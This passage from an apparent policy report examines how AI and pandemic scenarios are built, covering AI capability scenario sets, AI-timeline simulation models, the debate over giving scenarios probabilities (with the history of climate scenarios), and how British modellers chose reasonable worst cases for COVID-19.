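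The 2023 set did not have this problem because it had two scenarios with a capability score of 5, one with a safety score of 1 and the other with a safety score of 4. Restoring a highly capable and fairly secure scenario would take planners little effort and would not require them to believe it was likely.

The 2026 set also has no scenario with high capability and low adoption, since every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The UK Government acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would lead to more use, and that law, regulation or culture could prevent this. Again, the 2023 set included such a scenario, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. A reader who looks only at the 2026 scores might mistake the assumed link between capability and adoption for a finding.

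### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used morphological analysis with more, simpler factors. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI improves quickly or gradually and whether one developer or several dominate.

CFG started with 25 factors that could change major decisions on policy, investment or research. It dropped factors that mostly cause the others, such as a public backlash, and factors that mostly result from them, such as job losses, which left nine. It then turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, will agree to binding limits on the development of advanced AI.

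Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, combinations of answers. CFG removed many of them by judging which pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. Ruling out a pair removes 128 combinations and ruling out a triplet removes 64, so each judgement has a large effect. For example, CFG ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China unless AI can greatly speed up AI research. This judgement is open to dispute, since governments could start spending on a race merely because they expect AI to reach that point.

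CFG made some cuts for reasons other than plausibility. It left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG did not consider these futures unlikely, but it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. A reader of the finished scenarios could easily conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse, which CFG does not claim. The published notation also reverses this exclusion, ruling out open models *with* inadequate safeguards. This looks like a slip in the write-up, because one of the final endings, Decentralised Mayhem, has that combination. Readers can notice such slips only if the rules are published, which is a good reason to publish them.

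The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and asked 20 experts from outside the AI industry to comment. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long and stable rivalry was also plausible, so the final version includes both endings. CFG considered attaching likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

Unlike GO-Science, CFG includes a scenario in which AI hits a technical ceiling. In this scenario, called Plateau, developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. Plateau has two endings, which depend on the result of a huge training run in 2027. In the first, the run brings only modest gains, and people gradually find good uses for the AI they have. In the second, the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research group then breaks that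 model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions that spread online. Planners can use the training run as a signpost because its outcome would be known before most of the harm.

CFG also assumed that the computing power of the largest training run would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5 in Take-off, its fastest scenario, and that growth would slow over time. The slowdown factors are 0.7 for Plateau and 0.9 for Take-off. If these multiply the growth factor each year after the first, computing power grows by a factor of 2.8 over five years in Plateau and 183 in Take-off. The different starting rates alone would make the Take-off total about 5 times the Plateau total, and the different slowdown factors multiply that ratio by about 12. As with the OECD's rules, the assumed change in the growth rate matters more than the growth rate itself.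 All of CFG's starting rates are below the fourfold annual growth that Hobbs and colleagues report for the past, so none of the scenarios continues the historical trend.

For AI research, CFG used the RE-Bench benchmark and expected scores of up to about 1 by the end of 2025 in its Plateau scenario and about 1.2 in Take-off. The result in the AI Digest survey was 1.13, nearer to Take-off. The comparison is rough because CFG started from a 2024 score of 0.75 and the survey from 0.60. Even so, a planner who wants to keep using Plateau should raise its ceiling.

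### Simulating many futures

A simulation produces thousands of futures, while growth rules and combined uncertainties produce a handful that someone chose. The best-known simulation for AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, along with a model of how soon this might happen. It replaced that model in December, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the new one.

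The model has three stages. In the first, AI systems learn to do all of a company's programming. The project calls such a system an automated coder, and defines it as AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. In the second stage, AI systems match the best human researchers at "research taste", the ability to choose what to study, pick good experiments and learn from the results. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, and the model estimates how long they take to far surpass people at almost every mental task.

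For the first stage, the December version extends METR's trend until the task horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The trend slows if computing power or the number of researchers grows more slowly. It accelerates if AI speeds up AI research, or if each doubling of the task horizon is easier than the last, which the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario also assumes.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a forecaster gives each parameter a range of values and says how likely each value is. A computer then picks one value for every parameter, calculates when each milestone arrives, and repeats the process many times. If an automated coder arrives by 2030 in 40% of the runs, the estimated probability of that is 40%. This figure can look more objective than it is because, according to the AI Futures Project, data support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

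### One parameter, two decades

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares the 33-parameter AI Futures Model with an eight-parameter alternative. A more complex model can be more accurate, but it is harder to understand and can depend heavily on assumptions that few people examine. One of the 33 parameters is how much easier or harder each doubling of the task horizon becomes. Changing it alone can move the model's forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

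The pseudonymous blogger titotal had already criticised the AI Futures Project's earlier model in 2025, and identified the same kind of parameter as crucial. The project has since accepted much of this point, writing in a summer 2026 update that relying on the task horizon has "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get easier, and nobody knows what task horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite value would be enough.

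The update therefore adds a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the speed-up is now *u*, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every *T* months, the wait is

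$$t = T \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. The table shows how the waiting time changes when one estimate changes and the other two stay the same. The alternative values come from the update, and the waiting times are calculated from the estimates.

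| Estimate changed | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated coder needs a speed-up of 32, the full model's median | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.6 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 |
| Current speed-up is 4, from an Anthropic survey in April 2026 | 13 |
| Current speed-up is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 |

The main advantage of this method is that the threshold matters much less than it does for the task horizon. Its weak point is that nobody has measured the current speed-up well. Anthropic's survey figures come from employees' own estimates, which are probably too high. The two surveys behind the short doubling time also used different kinds of average, and the first covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. The lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these figures were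 too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

The update's other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that would suggest an automated coder exists. The full model now combines the results of all three methods in a weighted mixture, with the most weight on the programming speed-up. The three gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident in them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and already had views about the answer. They admit that these views may have influenced their choices. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, also looked at results from the simple speed-up model before settling on his own estimates for it.

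### What the simulated range does not cover

A simulation's range of results assumes that its equations are right, so it leaves out any uncertainty about the equations themselves. With its median parameters, the AI Futures Project's earlier model put a milestone similar to the automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while the December 2025 model put it in 2032. The project attributes most of this change to better equations, especially for how AI speeds up AI research, and less of it to new evidence. Someone relying on the earlier model's range would have had no warning of a shift that large.

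Lifland adjusts the model's results himself to try to allow for such errors. In December 2025 the model's median date for an automated coder, with his parameters, was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had also moved the earlier model's date, from December 2028 to 2030, and he thinks the later date now looks more accurate. In his adjusted forecast, there is a 10% chance that an automated coder will arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it will not arrive until after 2085.

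The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. One reason was the switch to METR's revised task suite, so part of the change came from remeasuring existing models. The summer update moved the project's dates slightly earlier again and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model seemed overconfident.

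Kokotajlo also checks the dates by comparing events with *AI 2027*. The project estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the speed in that scenario. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This check assumes that the world is following the scenario's plot at a slower pace, which is only partly true. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, but the project has seen no sign that this happened.

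With the summer update, the project also began forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, while its documents implied the opposite. In this report's terms, the resulting dates are projections, even though they have probabilities attached. A planner who thinks a pause is possible has to allow for it separately.

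Planners can also turn the simulation into a set of scenarios. They could pick three runs, in which an automated coder arrives in 2027, arrives in the early 2030s, or has not arrived by 2050, and look up the parameter values behind each. The late run might combine slow growth in computing power with doublings that get no easier. This gives every scenario a consistent list of causes, which growth rules alone do not provide. Planners can also look for different routes to the same date. For example, an automated coder could arrive in 2032 after steady progress or after a long slowdown followed by a sudden advance.

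## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues give the OECD's four scenarios no probabilities because the future of AI is so uncertain, and the UK Government treats the likelihood of its five scenarios as out of scope. Critics argue that planners cannot use scenarios without some idea of how likely they are, and will make up their own probabilities if advisers offer none. Climate scientists have argued about this since at least 2001, and the best evidence on the question comes from how people used climate scenarios.

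### The case for leaving probabilities out

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of AI progress, and the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. The UK Government argues more generally that risk differs from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot remove deep uncertainty. Giving a scenario a percentage under those conditions would make a guess look like a measurement.

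Probabilities also depend on how readers respond to the report. The British scenarios assume that the British government takes no new action, so any probability given to them would apply only if ministers read the report and did not act on it, or did not read it at all. The five scenarios also overlap. The future could mix parts of several or move from one to another, so forecasters cannot divide 100% among them as they stand.

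Overlap between scenarios is a good reason not to give them probabilities, but uncertainty alone is a weak one, because someone who is very unsure can spread the probabilities widely. The advisers also judge likelihood when they call a scenario plausible, since that means its probability is not negligible. The British report goes further in its key findings, stating that AI systems "will likely" be more autonomous by 2030 and that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the market.

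### What planners do without them

A planner with five scenarios and no probabilities may treat them as equally likely. The result then depends on how many scenarios the set happens to contain. Progress stalls or slows in two of the OECD's four scenarios and two of the five British ones, so equal odds give a 50% chance of slow progress with the first set and 40% with the second. The 2023 British set had two scenarios with the highest capability score, and the 2026 set has one. Equal odds would therefore have halved the probability of extremely capable AI, from 40% to 20%, over three years in which AI improved greatly.

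When scenarios have no probabilities, planners can also pick whichever one suits them without having to defend how likely it is. A department that wants money for retraining can plan for Transformation Economy, and a finance ministry that doesn't want to pay can plan for Slow Burn.

Readers may also mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction of when its events will happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described "one of many possible futures" in *AI 2027*, but in November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings about the title. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, there is an 85% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive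 in some other year or never.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without assigning them probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if the experts did not estimate it, people who knew less would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated observations, but emissions a century ahead depend on social choices that happen only once. They argued that expert probabilities for such choices would be opinion presented as science.

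The IPCC's own report already contained some evidence for Schneider's view. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, reports that researchers had often taken a single high-emission scenario, IS92a, from the previous set of six as their baseline. The IPCC had advised them to use the full range of that set, which dated from 1992.

The same thing happened with the next generation of scenarios. Researchers chose four pathways from the published literature so that climate modellers could start work before the matching economic scenarios were ready. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Many users treated it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policy. But many futures are possible without new policy, and the scenario experts insisted that none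 was more likely than the others. Hausfather and Peters in 2020, and Pielke and Ritchie in 2021, warned against this use of RCP8.5 because its assumptions, especially about coal, were outdated and implausible.

Much of the commentary since then has been partisan. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026) is scathing about the critics of RCP8.5, but it concedes that consultants and banks have used climate projections as if they were predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed one particular pathway was the most likely. It gives no figures, but these admissions are more credible because they come from a defender of the scenarios.

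The latest climate scenarios leave out the highest emission levels of the earlier set. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They also found that many of the old low pathways no longer match what has happened since 2020, so the plausible range has narrowed at both ends.

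Their new High scenario has the highest emissions they consider plausible. It assumes that governments abandon existing climate policies and that clean technology does not keep developing as it has so far, and they state that it is not business as usual. The Medium scenario extends current policies, but they warn readers not to treat it as the most likely. Across all the scenarios, they expect warming in 2100 of between about 1.5 °C and almost 3.5 °C above the late nineteenth-century level.

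Even if an emissions pathway is implausible, the warming it would cause is still possible. RealClimate points out that lower emissions could have similar effects if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming releases more carbon from land and sea. The judgement about emissions also depends on ignoring climate damage, which Van Vuuren and colleagues leave out of the scenarios so that other researchers can estimate it without counting it twice. This omission matters most for the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest and might reduce economic activity or change policy.

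Van Vuuren and colleagues give their scenarios no probabilities, but they do expect the extreme scenarios to be less likely than those in the middle, because they built the extremes by pushing assumptions to the edge of what is plausible. Planners can use this ranking. Other researchers have produced probabilistic projections of emissions, but these require subjective judgements on which the field does not agree.

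The record supports Schneider on how users behave. In each of two generations of scenarios, users favoured a high-emission one against the advice of the people who made them. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the probabilities would have been hard to estimate. Experts who assigned a probability to RCP8.5 in the late 2000s could easily have failed to foresee the later fall in the price of solar power. But they could have revised a bad probability within a year, whereas new climate pathways take about a decade to produce. Advisers who cannot defend exact percentages should at least rank their scenarios and name any that planners should not use as a baseline.

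### A story and the class it represents

Before giving a scenario a probability, forecasters have to decide whether it covers the exact story or a wider class of futures. *AI 2027* describes events month by month, including thefts, elections and decisions by particular governments, and the chance that all of them happen as written is close to zero. Planners are interested in the class of futures that the story represents, such as all those in which AI takes over AI research before 2030.

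Every added detail lowers the probability of a story, or at best leaves it unchanged. For two events *A* and *B*,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

and the last term cannot exceed 1. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over AI research by 2030. If it does, there is an 80% chance that an American company gets there first, then a 50% chance that the US government takes control of the company, and then a 50% chance that a rival steals the model. The full story has a probability of 8%, a fifth of the probability of the class. A story with ten details that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, has a probability of 11%.

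Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, but tends to make it seem more likely to readers because it supplies causes and makes the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed description as more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. This is a reason to publish the probability of the broader class of outcomes alongside the scenario.

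The distinction also matters when events contradict a story. If China did not merge its AI projects in mid-2026, as *AI 2027* described, the story as written is already wrong, but the probability of the wider class of similar scenarios has hardly changed.

### Dividing probability among scenarios

LEAP asks which of three scenarios for 2030 will best match reality. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) relays, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. One scenario has to be the closest, so every possible future belongs to one of the three and their shares can add up to 100%.

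LEAP's 2025 shares are predictions of how the panel will vote, so they are not quite probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a later survey, from October 2025 to February 2026, in which respondents gave probabilities. The table compares the results of the two surveys. One share in each row is 100% minus the other two.

| Panel | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
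|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (predicted votes) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists, 2025–26 (probabilities) | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The AI experts in the later survey gave slow progress 38%, almost the same as the economists, and superforecasters gave it 45%, so the gap is not simply due to economists being more sceptical. A planner who wants probabilities should therefore prefer the later survey, although LEAP's panel is much larger.

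Because each future is matched to the closest scenario, one far beyond the rapid scenario counts as rapid and a complete halt counts as slow, so the 14% doesn't show how likely the most extreme outcomes are. The parts of a scenario can also arrive years apart. In the moderate scenario, AI in 2030 can do coding tasks that take a person five days, and robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks. By Faisal's account, models could already finish about a week's work in autumn 2026. If household robots are still poor in 2030, panelists will have to decide whether coding or robotics matters more.

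Ordered levels avoid some of this trouble because they cannot overlap. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans), leaving 30% for all lower levels. But planners can learn little from these levels about what to prepare for, because AI could be as important as electricity in a peaceful world or a violent one.

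### Forecasting what follows from each scenario

Advisers can forecast what would happen in each scenario without giving the scenarios probabilities. In the economic survey, the median economist expected the American economy's long-run growth to be 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. That difference would make the economy 25% larger in 2050. With rapid progress, the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, and economists attribute about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

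Planners can combine such forecasts with whatever probabilities they believe. If scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and expected outcome *xᵢ*, the overall expectation is

$$\bar{x} = p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + p_3x_3$$

The economists' median forecasts are 3.5% growth under rapid progress, which they give a 14% chance, and 2.5% growth overall. Treated as averages, these medians imply growth of about 2.3% if progress is slow or moderate. A planner who gives rapid progress a 40% chance should then expect 2.8% growth overall. The rapid scenario adds less than 0.2 points to the economists' overall forecast, so a planner who sees only that forecast could overlook it.

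Knowing which scenario will occur would still leave economic growth uncertain. The economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1% to 7%, so it includes growth slower than they expect overall. The disagreement was mostly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. A set of scenarios that varies only the speed of progress, like the OECD's growth rules, therefore leaves out the larger source of disagreement.

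Forecasts can also be conditional on policies. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Assuming cost-effective precautions, they put only five above 10%.

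There is reason to doubt the absolute numbers. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more, while LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to an event that requires far fewer deaths. The risks surely overlap, and the MIT panel also counted gradual harms such as inequality, but a gap that large needs more explanation. The comparison between the estimates with and without precautions may be more useful, if the experts imagined the same world apart from the precautions. But they may have pictured governments acting only after the danger had become obvious, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

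### Forecasting signposts

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposed another way to connect the two methods. Planners first write scenarios for the distant future, then ask forecasters about nearer events that would show which scenario is developing. The forecasters don't have to assign a probability to a whole scenario, and their answers can be scored within a year or two.

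A signpost is useful only if it is much more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the signpost is that by the end of 2028 a company sells a robot that can do most of the housework in an unfamiliar home. The table updates the economists' probability for each scenario using an assumed chance of the signpost in that scenario. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

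| Scenario | Starting probability | Assumed chance of signpost | If it appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 5% | 10% | 46% |
| Moderate | 47% | 20% | 48% | 47% |
| Rapid | 14% | 60% | 43% | 7% |

The robot's appearance would triple the probability of rapid progress but barely change that of moderate progress, so a planner who mainly cares about the moderate scenario needs a different signpost. The figures also imply an overall chance of 20% that the robot will appear. If forecasters gave it 50% when asked directly, either the starting probabilities or the assumed chances would have to change. Advisers can run this check without publishing any probabilities for their scenarios.

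Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried a version of this for AI. They wrote four scenarios for 2030 and held a workshop for about 20 people, where teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answered related questions. Only five or six people forecast each question on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the small pilot mentioned earlier, used hypothetical test results as signposts. Forecasts conditional on such results provide the link between signpost and scenario that the robot example had to assume. Collecting these forecasts before the results are known also makes it harder for people to explain away a result they dislike.

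## Constructing a reasonable worst case

Some decisions call for one severe case instead of a set of scenarios. A hospital manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to prepare, for example, needs a single number. Planning for the median forecast would provide too few beds, and planning for the worst imaginable outcome would require more than anyone could pay for. British officials use a reasonable worst case for such decisions, and their COVID-19 papers show in unusual detail how scientists chose one.

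SPI-M-O's *Planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020) defines a reasonable worst case as a plausible scenario that is "stretching and challenging". Planners who prepare for it should be ready for most forms the risk could take. The National Risk Register, the public version of the British government's classified assessment of the country's most serious risks, has a stricter definition. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

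These definitions can lead to different cases. In SPI-M-O's *Update on planning and reasonable worst-case scenarios* (2020), the modellers called a scenario worse than their own "a realistic possibility", so they had not chosen the worst plausible one. The register also gives each case a likelihood, which SPI-M-O declined to do. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a method similar to the register's. Officials draft the scenario, then estimate how likely it is within five years and how much damage it would do. For malicious acts such as cyberattacks, the register's assessments cover only two years, because those threats change faster. In the register's worst case for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. Its estimated likelihood is 5% to 25% over five years.

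### Six choices

Planners should start with the decision the worst case will inform, because this determines what they need to measure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a government briefing from early 2020 that gave a worst case of 525,000 deaths. It also estimated that 17% to 20% of the workforce might be unable to work in the peak weeks, a figure more useful to a power company than the death toll.

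Which case is worst can depend on the period covered and the measure of severity. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (March 2020) uses "worst" and "optimistic" to refer only to deaths in the first wave. The modellers expected later waves to be larger if fewer people caught the virus in the first one. The optimistic case for the first six months could therefore have been the worse one over two years.

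Next, planners choose which parameters to set pessimistically, and how pessimistically to set them. SPI-M-O judged that the doubling time of infections mattered most. Imperial College London's model used 3.3 days and the University of Warwick's used 4, and SPI-M-O took the shorter one as a precaution. Over four weeks of unchecked growth, the shorter doubling time produces 2.8 times as many infections. For R, SPI-M-O used 2.8 before any protective measures. It could not rule out a higher value, but considered one too far from other countries' experience to be worth planning for.

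The choice of protections can matter more than any parameter. The table compares the early 2020 briefing with three later cases, from the SAGE secretariat's *Reasonable Worst-Case Planning Scenario* (2020), SPI-M-O's May paper, and the SPI-M secretariat's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario* (2020).

| Case | Protections assumed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | None | 525,000 |
| 29 March 2020 | Existing measures for six months, with poor compliance | 50,000 by September |
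| 20 May 2020 | Measures eased on 1 June and restored after four weeks | 59,000 in 16 weeks |
| 30 July 2020 | New measures in mid-September and at the end of November | 85,000 by the end of March 2021 |

All four were reasonable worst cases for the same disease in the same country, yet the first had about ten times as many deaths as the second. The number of deaths also depended on compliance with the March measures. The models gave around 50,000 deaths in the first wave if poor compliance left R just below 1, and around 10,000 if good compliance cut it to about 0.6. SPI-M-O's *Worst-case projections, 7 January 2021* (2021) again assumed that protections would fail, this time in a case where England's new national restrictions had no effect on the epidemic. A planner who sees only the number of deaths cannot tell which of these assumptions produced it.

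### The case of May 2020

By May the government was preparing to relax restrictions. SPI-M-O, SAGE and the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, agreed on five candidate scenarios. In three of them R settled at 1 from 18 May, 1 June or 1 July, and infections stayed level. In the other two R rose to 1.7 for four weeks, starting on 1 June or 1 July, until the government brought back restrictions and R fell to 0.7. SPI-M-O chose the scenario in which R rose to 1.7 on 1 June, because more people would still be infected then than on 1 July and the second peak would be higher.

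The modellers also tried R values of 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4. All four groups considered 2.4 highly unlikely or almost certain not to happen, but they agreed that R could reach 2.0 in certain circumstances. SPI-M-O still used 1.7, which several ordinary combinations of reopened shops, workplaces and schools could have produced. It was more pessimistic about how well renewed restrictions would work. R may have fallen as low as 0.5 or 0.6 during the first lockdown, but SPI-M-O assumed 0.7 because it expected people to comply less the second time.

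SPI-M-O also had to choose a model. The one from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gave results about twice as high as the others, mainly because it started from 2,210 deaths in the first week of June, while the others started from 910 to 1,250. SPI-M-O set it aside for that reason, which is hard to defend because the same paper warns that the level on 1 June could be higher than any of the models predicted.

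Of the other three models, the one from Bristol and Exeter was too simple to provide the regional and other breakdowns planners needed. SPI-M-O chose Warwick's model over Imperial's because it was slightly more pessimistic. SPI-M-O amended the case after SAGE discussed it on 21 May. The Cabinet Office did not use it for planning across government, according to SPI-M-O's *COVID-19 reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 21 May 2020* (2020).

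### Warwick and Imperial in July

The Cabinet Office specified most of the July case before anyone ran a model. Infections would double by the end of August and again in early September, stay level until the end of October, then quadruple in November, reaching 16 times the July level by December. The four candidate scenarios differed only in how the government then responded. It would cut contacts outside the household to 25%, 35% or 50% of normal until the end of March 2021. The 50% option had two versions, one with full contact in schools and one without. SPI-M-O chose 50% with full contact in schools, the weakest response of the four.

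The Warwick and Imperial models differed on whether this response would work. Warwick's started with more infections because the team had fitted it to blood-donor tests suggesting that 16% of Londoners had antibodies by late May. It produced a larger winter wave, but so many people became immune that even the weakest measures controlled it. Imperial's model started from about 2,600 infections a day, close to the current estimate. Its December limit on contacts corresponded to the transmission level already assumed for November, so the measures changed almost nothing.

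The two models estimated similar numbers of deaths, about 63,000 for Warwick and 65,000 for Imperial, although they covered slightly different periods and used different counts of deaths. SPI-M-O chose Imperial's result as the more pessimistic because the epidemic remained out of control and the health service faced heavy demand for longer. The duration of that demand was a sensible criterion for a case meant to test hospitals.

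The final version had 85,000 deaths, a quarter of them in its last four weeks. About 5,100 people a week were still dying when the scenario ended. If it had ended four weeks earlier, it would have shown about 64,000 deaths from the same epidemic.

Several other assumptions were not pessimistic. The case assumed that contact tracing and isolation would cut transmission outside the home by 40%, that immunity would last throughout, and that nobody would die for lack of hospital capacity. It also assumed that the government would stop the growth in mid-September. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) reported on 23 September that the epidemic was close to exceeding the worst case.

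### Stacking pessimistic values

A common way to build a severe case is to set every uncertain factor to a pessimistic value. This can produce a much more extreme case than the planner intended. Suppose that total harm is the product of *n* factors, each with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. All the factors have the same spread, and any two of their logarithms have correlation ρ. If the planner sets each factor at its 90th percentile, the logarithm of the product lies

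$$z = 1.28\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations above its median. For five independent factors, *z* is 2.87, which is close to the 99.8th percentile, so the chance of a worse outcome is about 1 in 480. If the factors always move together, *z* is 1.28 and the chance stays at 1 in 10.

The table shows the intermediate cases, assuming that each factor's 90th percentile is twice its median. The stacked case is then always 32 times the median outcome.

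| Correlation between factors | Chance of an outcome worse than the stacked case | True 1-in-10 outcome, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 480 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 61 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 20 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 32 |

A planner who wanted a 1-in-10 case but treated independent factors as if they moved together would prepare for nearly seven times as much harm as intended. The figure of 1 in 480 includes outcomes where a few factors are terrible and the rest are ordinary, so it is far higher than the 1 in 100,000 chance that all five factors exceed their 90th percentiles at once. With ten independent factors, setting each at its 90th percentile gives a case with a chance of only about 1 in 40,000.

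Stacking also affects a case's place in the National Risk Register, which sorts likelihood into five bands. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a new pandemic in the next five years. A case that only one pandemic in ten would exceed has a 2% chance, which puts it in the middle band of 1% to 5%. If the planner stacks five independent factors, the chance falls to about 0.04%, which puts it in the lowest band of less than 0.2%. Officials might then dismiss the risk of a severe pandemic because of how the planner built the case.

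It is better to choose a probability for the total harm first and work backwards to the individual factors. For a 1-in-10 outcome, five independent factors need only be at their 72nd percentiles, or at their 84th if the correlation between them is 0.5. Planners with a simulation can pick a run near the chosen percentile of total harm. If nobody knows the correlation, planners should say how much the case's probability depends on it.

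SPI-M-O limited the problem by taking each worst case from a single model. It also told planners to use only one group's estimates of severity, to keep the numbers consistent. Combining Warwick's higher infection numbers with Imperial's continued spread would have meant counting many people as both immune and still able to catch the virus.

With AI, a single cause could worsen several factors together. A more capable model might attract more attackers, help each of them succeed more often and leave defenders less time to respond. Planners who treated these factors as independent would think a worst case that combines them was much less likely than it is. The correlation could also be negative if the same model helped defenders more than attackers.

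### Criticism from the Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) examined how well the country had prepared before 2020. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the inquiry found that officials assessing risk had relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and had planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. They had also neglected long-term risks, vulnerable people and the way one emergency can set off another, and had not connected their plans closely enough to their risk assessments.

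Relying on a single scenario probably contributed to the neglect of prevention. If a scenario begins with much of the country already infected, planners will think about hospital beds, staff absences and burials. They have less reason to ask whether testing and tracing could keep infections down.

SPI-M-O had a similar worry about its own July case. In a separate paper, SPI-M-O (2020) described four ways that autumn could go. The official worst case resembled the one in which infections rose quickly across the country, which would be relatively easy to notice. SPI-M-O was more concerned about a slow national rise, or fast growth that began in scattered places, because either could go undetected while the virus spread among young adults with mild symptoms. A plan that would work in the official worst case could still fail in an outbreak that looked milder and wasn't noticed in time.

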